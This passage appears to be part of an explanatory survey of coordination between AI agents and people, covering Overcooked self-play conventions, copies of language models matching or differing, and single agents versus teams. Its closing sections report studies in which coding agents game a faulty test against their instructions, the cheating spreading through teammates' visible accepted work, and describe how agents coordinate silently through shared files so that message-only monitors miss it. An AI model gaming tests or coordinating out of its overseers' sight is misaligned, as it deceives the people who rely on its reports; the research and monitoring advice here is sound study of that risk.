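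The self-play agents' habits were often simple. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. If the person filled the bottom pot, the agent still waited for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they played as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into anyone who went the other way until that person gave up. Either direction works if both cooks follow it, so the choice of direction is a convention, like the meaning of "red".

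### A joint plan that only one cook follows

The planner is the closest thing in the study to a central controller. At every step, it plans actions for both cooks but controls only one. It then observes what the partner did and makes a new joint plan.

When two copies of the planner play together, both make the same calculation from the same kitchen state, so each cook's actions match the other's plan. The pair scored higher than the self-play agents did. When paired with the imitator, the planner scored far below what was possible with that partner.

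Carroll and colleagues give an example that explains why. One pot holds a finished soup and the other still needs an onion. The person is better placed to add the onion, and the planner's cook can deliver the soup faster, so the best joint plan gives them those jobs. But the person goes to fetch a dish, apparently to deliver the soup. The planner's new plan still has the person turning round to get the onion, and its own cook keeps heading for a dish. Both cooks are now trying to deliver the same soup, and nobody is filling the other pot.

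Replanning doesn't solve the problem, because each new plan updates the partner's position but is still based on the partner playing perfectly from then on. The plans also depend on perfect movement, and Carroll and colleagues noticed that much of the drop seemed to occur because people act far more slowly. Under a real central controller, the second cook follows the plan because the controller directs that cook too.

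A mistake like this does more harm in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. Carroll and colleagues show this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent prepares for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects 8 points because it assumes its partner will choose well, but the partner's mistake leaves them both with 1. Self-play can therefore train agents to beat people without training them to work with people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the success of mixed human and bot teams in Dota 2 may have come from the bots' individual skill.

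Giving the planner an exact model of its partner solved the problem. When the model was of a slightly different partner, the planner often got stuck in loops and could do much worse. Carroll and colleagues ran the planner in only two of the five kitchens because the calculations were too slow in the others.

### Kitchens that change

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. During training, a self-play agent encounters only the situations that it and its copies create. A new partner soon leads it into unfamiliar situations, where it may act badly even if no convention is involved. They thought this was unlikely to be the main cause, but suggested training one agent on many kitchens, since it might then have to learn habits that also suit people.

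*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) later supported this explanation, finding that agents failed with new partners in the original game mostly because they lacked experience with the situations those partners create. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence about conventions than many researchers had assumed.

In 2025, Jha and colleagues ran a version of the experiment Carroll had suggested. They trained a single self-play agent on many computer-generated kitchens and found that it also worked better with new partners, including people. A rule such as "always use the top pot" is useless in a kitchen with no top pot, so the agent had to learn more general ways of sharing the work.

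But varied surroundings do not remove every convention. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training in a game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. The agents did well when the goals moved to new places, but worse with partners from other runs. In Overcooked, agents from different runs also had different habits. When carrying an onion below a pot, agents from some runs favoured moving left, while others favoured moving up to the pot.

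Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the kitchens and the partners. They first trained a population of agents on many kitchens, then trained a new agent with members of that population. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. Jha and colleagues had tried combining the two kinds of variety with standard networks, without good results. In the goal game, with new partners and new goal positions, the new agent scored about twice as much as one trained only on varied surroundings.

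In Overcooked, 73 people played with this agent and five others in two of the original kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score and people rated it the most adaptable, though it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the other five had. This is good evidence that varied experience helps with human partners. But the test covered only short games in two kitchens, and in the original Overcooked neither cook needs information from the other.

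### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to make communication and coordination matter more. It adds chance events and gives the two cooks different information, so one may have to learn something from the other. In some layouts, the cooks also need to establish a convention during the game.

The table combines Gessler and colleagues' results, as Chirra and colleagues report them, with those of programs written by GPT-6 Astra. "Wider self-play" means self-play with a broader range of situations in training. Negative scores mean penalties outweighed rewards.

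| Layout | Self-play agents with copies | Self-play agents in cross-play | Wider self-play in cross-play | Astra's programs with copies | Astra's programs in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 198 | 191 |
| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 213 | 211 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 138 | 137 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | 152 | 150 |
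| Test-time convention, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | 161 | 155 |
| Test-time convention, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | 214 | 177 |

Wider experience helped considerably in the first layout but left cross-play scores below zero in four of the six layouts. Other-Play did somewhat better in some layouts, but its highest cross-play score was 62. A fixed policy that avoids arbitrary conventions is not enough when the partners have to create a new convention as they play.

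GPT-6 Astra's programs scored only slightly lower in cross-play than in self-play, except in the last layout. Chirra and colleagues found that the programs their language models wrote could signal a convention, detect when a partner departed from it, and switch to another. When they instead asked the models to maximize the self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with their own copies, but the gap between self-play and cross-play grew.

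These runs were not as separate as networks trained from different random weights, because the same language model wrote all of Astra's programs. Its earlier training may have given the programs shared ideas about how to cooperate, making them compatible. Programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also worked well together. Different companies trained the two models, but both may have learned similar ideas from human writing. Memory of the test is a less likely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and the programs also did well together in two newly designed kitchens. Chirra and colleagues did not measure how much the models' earlier training contributed.

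## Language-model agents as teammates

GPT-6 Astra wrote its Overcooked programs before play began, but a language model can also control a character directly. At each step, the model receives a description of the game and replies with an action. A team of such agents is usually several instances of one model, each with its own conversation as its memory.

These instances have the same weights, like the five copies in OpenAI Five, and they usually receive nearly the same prompt. But OpenAI Five's copies had trained together for a shared reward, whereas a language model learns mostly from text and from feedback on its own answers, usually without practising in a team. Its copies therefore start a game with a lot of shared knowledge about the world and how people cooperate, but with no roles or conventions worked out for that game.

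### Matching and differing

Suppose two copies with the same prompt each choose an option without communicating, and let pₖ be the probability that a copy chooses option k. The chance that they choose the same one is

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

If each copy names Paris 80% of the time and Tokyo 20%, two copies agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. They would score 68% of the time in a game that rewards matching and 32% in a game that rewards differing. More random choices would lower the first score and raise the second.

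In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models and 301 people on 12 requests, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

| Goal | Copies of one model | People |
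|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the partner | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from the partner | 27% | 4% |

In the last two rows, the copies succeeded 72% of the time when the goal was to match and 73% when it was to differ. But differing should be far easier with thousands of cities to choose from, and people succeeded at it 96% of the time.

The formula explains much of this. When Ballestero and colleagues paired different models or raised the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), agreement fell regardless of the goal. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference to the results.

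However, the trade-off is strict only if the probabilities stay the same, and most models changed theirs to suit the goal. The number 1 made up 5.8% of answers when any positive number was acceptable, and 78.8% when the partners had to match. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85% of the time when they had to match and 12% when they had to differ, but copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed more than 90% of the time in both cases.

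More recent models can do well at both. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, gave pairs of instances a table of rewards and told each instance that its partner was the same model. On their scale, 1 is the best joint result, −1 is the worst, and 0 is a baseline from game theory for players who choose separately. In games that reward different actions, several small open models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. The instances played as Player 1 and Player 2, and the stronger models may have used these labels to decide who did what. However, Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no such index.

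Larger teams were harder for the models. In games between teams of two or three, most of the small models scored below the baseline, especially when they had three actions to choose from. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two stronger models out of these games because of the cost.

### Two instances and eight balls

Real tasks often require agents to make different choices at some times and the same choice at others. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two instances of a Qwen3.5 model have ten steps to collect eight balls. They choose simultaneously and cannot send messages. In one version, an instance gets a ball only if the other instance picks a different one. In another, both must pick the same ball.

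If the instances choose with the same probabilities, they pick different balls with a chance of at most 7/8 when eight remain, 5/6 when six remain, and so on. Their chance of finishing in the minimum of four steps is therefore at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

They have six spare steps, but each collision uses one up.

The instances received an ordinary prompt that asked for reasoning before each action. Across the ball task and two similar tasks, surveying areas and searching rooms, they finished 96.7% of episodes when they had to choose the same target and 40.7% when they had to divide the targets. With the temperature at zero, they always failed to divide the balls. They picked the same ball, collided, and then changed their choices in the same way.

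Calling one instance "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help at zero temperature. The labels distinguished the instances but didn't specify which balls each should take, and the instances had no joint training in which to learn this. Numbers were enough for the robots at the narrow door because their network had learned what the numbers meant.

Yuan and colleagues also asked each instance to predict its partner's choice and respond to it. Success rose to 72.7% when the instances had to divide the targets but fell to 86.7% when they had to match. The instances most needed accurate predictions when dividing the targets, but only about 30% of their predictions were right in that version, compared with more than 90% in the matching version.

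A different prompt almost solved the problem. It included instructions for each instance to work out whether the targets required the team to meet, split up or take turns, then plan for the whole team and carry out its own role's part. For example, both might number the balls from left to right, with the Leader starting at one end and the Follower at the other. Success rose to 99.3% for dividing, 100% for matching and 99.3% when the scene contained both kinds of target. The instances had the same information and derived the same plan, so neither needed to know what the other was choosing at that moment.

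In Overcooked, the same prompt raised the average from 2.41 to 3.67 dishes per episode, compared with 3.09 for the prediction prompt. It made little difference on the hardest of the six levels. The method also depends on the instances reasoning alike, and Yuan and colleagues note that agents with different reasoning styles can derive different plans. Carroll and colleagues' planner had the same problem when its partner was not a copy of itself.

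### Ten guesses that must add up

Larger groups may need several roles at once. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a guessing game in which ten instances each name a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden number. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know how many players there are.

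Suppose the hidden number is 123. If all ten copies guess 12, the total is 120, which is too low, and if they all guess 13, it is 130, which is too high. Copies that always make the same guess can reach only multiples of ten, so they alternate between these totals forever. To succeed, some must guess higher than others, for example seven guessing 12 and three guessing 13.

Riedl compared three prompts. The first was plain, the second gave each instance a persona (such as a quantum computing engineer in Berlin), and the third gave it a persona and also asked it to consider what the others might guess. The table shows the percentage of groups that found the number, out of 100 groups for each model and prompt.

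| Model | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas and considering others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Personas helped the three larger models, most clearly Qwen3. In the main experiment with GPT-4.1, which used 200 groups per prompt, success rates did not differ significantly between prompts. Changing which personas a GPT-4.1 group received also made no detectable difference. This suggests that personas work more by making the instances' inputs different than by adding expertise.

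Riedl also tested whether the agents' current guesses jointly predicted the group's next error. With GPT-4.1, they did reliably only when the prompt asked the agents to consider one another, which Riedl interprets as a change from a collection of individuals to an integrated group. The evidence that this integration improves play is weaker, since the success rate hardly changed. Lasting differences between agents are not enough for success either, since they appeared in at least 80% of the Llama 3.1 8B groups, which nearly always failed.

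The models may also be more capable than this task shows, because every prompt included an instruction to start from the midpoint of the remaining range, which encourages copies to make the same guess.

### Language models in Hanabi and Overcooked

Shared knowledge seems to help when different language models play together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 models in Hanabi with two to five players. It reports that when two different models were paired, their score reliably fell between the scores that the weaker and the stronger model achieved with their own copies. Self-play networks from different training runs do not show this pattern. The language models probably relied less on private codes than those networks did, and more on ideas about the game that they had all learned from human writing.

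Language models don't always settle on one convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses the game in which Alice can signal "cat" or "dog" with a lamp, or accept a penalty to let Bob see the pet. The models called the convention they chose the natural one, but they didn't always choose the same one. Coordination got worse when the two players were instances of one model with different roles. Renaming the actions without changing the rules also made GPT models more likely to accept the penalty.

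One language model can instead control every character. In a cooking game, MindAgent uses a single model to issue each character's next command. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (2024) credits central control with consistency and efficiency, but notes that the central model can become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. *DuoCook* (2026) also has one model control both cooks, mainly from an image of the kitchen. It does not test how well a model works with a separately controlled partner, so its scores cannot show which arrangement is better.

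### One agent or a team of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a more direct comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single agent and several kinds of team had the same tools and the same total computing budget:

- Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their results without checking them.
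- In a centralised team, one agent divided the work among the others and collected the results.
- Decentralised agents discussed the task with one another in rounds.
- Hybrid teams combined a coordinating agent with direct discussion.

In the "centralised" setup, the agents have a coordinator but still choose their own actions. The single agent is closer to a central controller, since it has all the information in one memory and makes every decision.

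The table gives average success as a percentage on four of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |

In the Minecraft task, agents craft an item from materials in an inventory. Hybrid teams scored 35%, the best result for any team but still far below the single agent. A single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks into the crafting grid. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although the first two jobs needed almost no work. The team then spent much of its budget on messages.

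In financial analysis, the agents could do more tasks at the same time, such as searching news and company filings. Every team beat the single agent, including the independent team, whose members did not exchange messages.

The Minecraft result is weak evidence about teams of game characters. The task had only one inventory and one sequence of actions, so extra agents had no characters of their own to control. If several characters had to gather wood and stone in different places, separate agents might save time.

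Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Office work was a partial exception, with a small gain for decentralised teams. Since current models can do much more alone than those in the study, teams may now be worth using only on harder tasks.

### Training language models as a team

Developers can also give language models the joint practice they usually lack. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes MAGRPO, an early method that treats collaborative writing and coding as a cooperative game and gives every agent the same team reward. The method does not directly address free-riding, in which an agent contributes little but still receives the reward.

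*Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports large gains from training agents within a team. On planning tasks, accuracy rose from 14–47% to 96.0–99.5%. Average gains in coding and mathematics were smaller, at about 4 to 18 percentage points. Training made the agents more specialised in their roles. Whether they did better with one shared network or a separate network for each role depended on the task.

Many systems train only the planning agent and leave its workers unchanged. *Avalon-M1* (2026) instead trains every agent on one collective reward, without estimating each agent's contribution, and lets roles and a hierarchy develop during training. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Park and colleagues in which models trained together collaborated better than models trained separately. Joint training can therefore matter for language models, even though they begin with far more common knowledge than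 a randomly initialised network.

### Cheating that spreads through visible work

Agents that never trained together can still pick up habits from one another during a task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 coding agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

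Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. No teammate asked them to cheat, and their instructions still forbade it.

The cheat may have spread because the label made it look permitted, or because agents learned from the record how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered. But in another experiment, a reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

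Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the code of six neighbours, and made one agent cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

In the first round of one team experiment, 33% of agents cheated when the record was still empty and they had seen none of their teammates' work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the prompt saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A shared prompt can therefore push many copies towards the same behaviour even if they don't influence each other.

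Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single planted cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

This was imitation rather than a division of labour, because each agent could cheat without the others' help. But it shows that agents on a team can come to behave alike when they see each other's work, even if that behaviour goes against their instructions.

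### Watching a team that sends no messages

Monitoring only the messages between agents can miss coordination. Yuan and colleagues' instances divided up the balls without exchanging messages, and the copying in Vaid's teams happened without any request to cheat. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model a shared wiki with no list of pages. The copies often met at the same page title although nobody had told them where to look. This happened more often in larger groups and less often in groups that mixed two models. Monitors therefore also need to record shared files, test results and anything else that one agent can change and another can see.

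Similar behaviour does not prove that instances are coordinating. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies gave the same answer 58% of the time when they had no reason to match. A useful baseline is how often instances act alike when they work separately on the same prompt.

Monitors can change what an agent sees and check whether its actions change. They might hide the shared record, alter a label or replace a teammate with a different model. Finding a suspicious note in a shared file is not enough to show coordination, because the other agents may have ignored it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a signal can carry information about its sender without affecting its receiver.

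Tests of single agents can miss the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna seldom cheated when working alone, so Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during safety tests. Mixing models in a team may make silent agreement less likely, but in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, mixed pairs were also worse at matching when matching was the goal.
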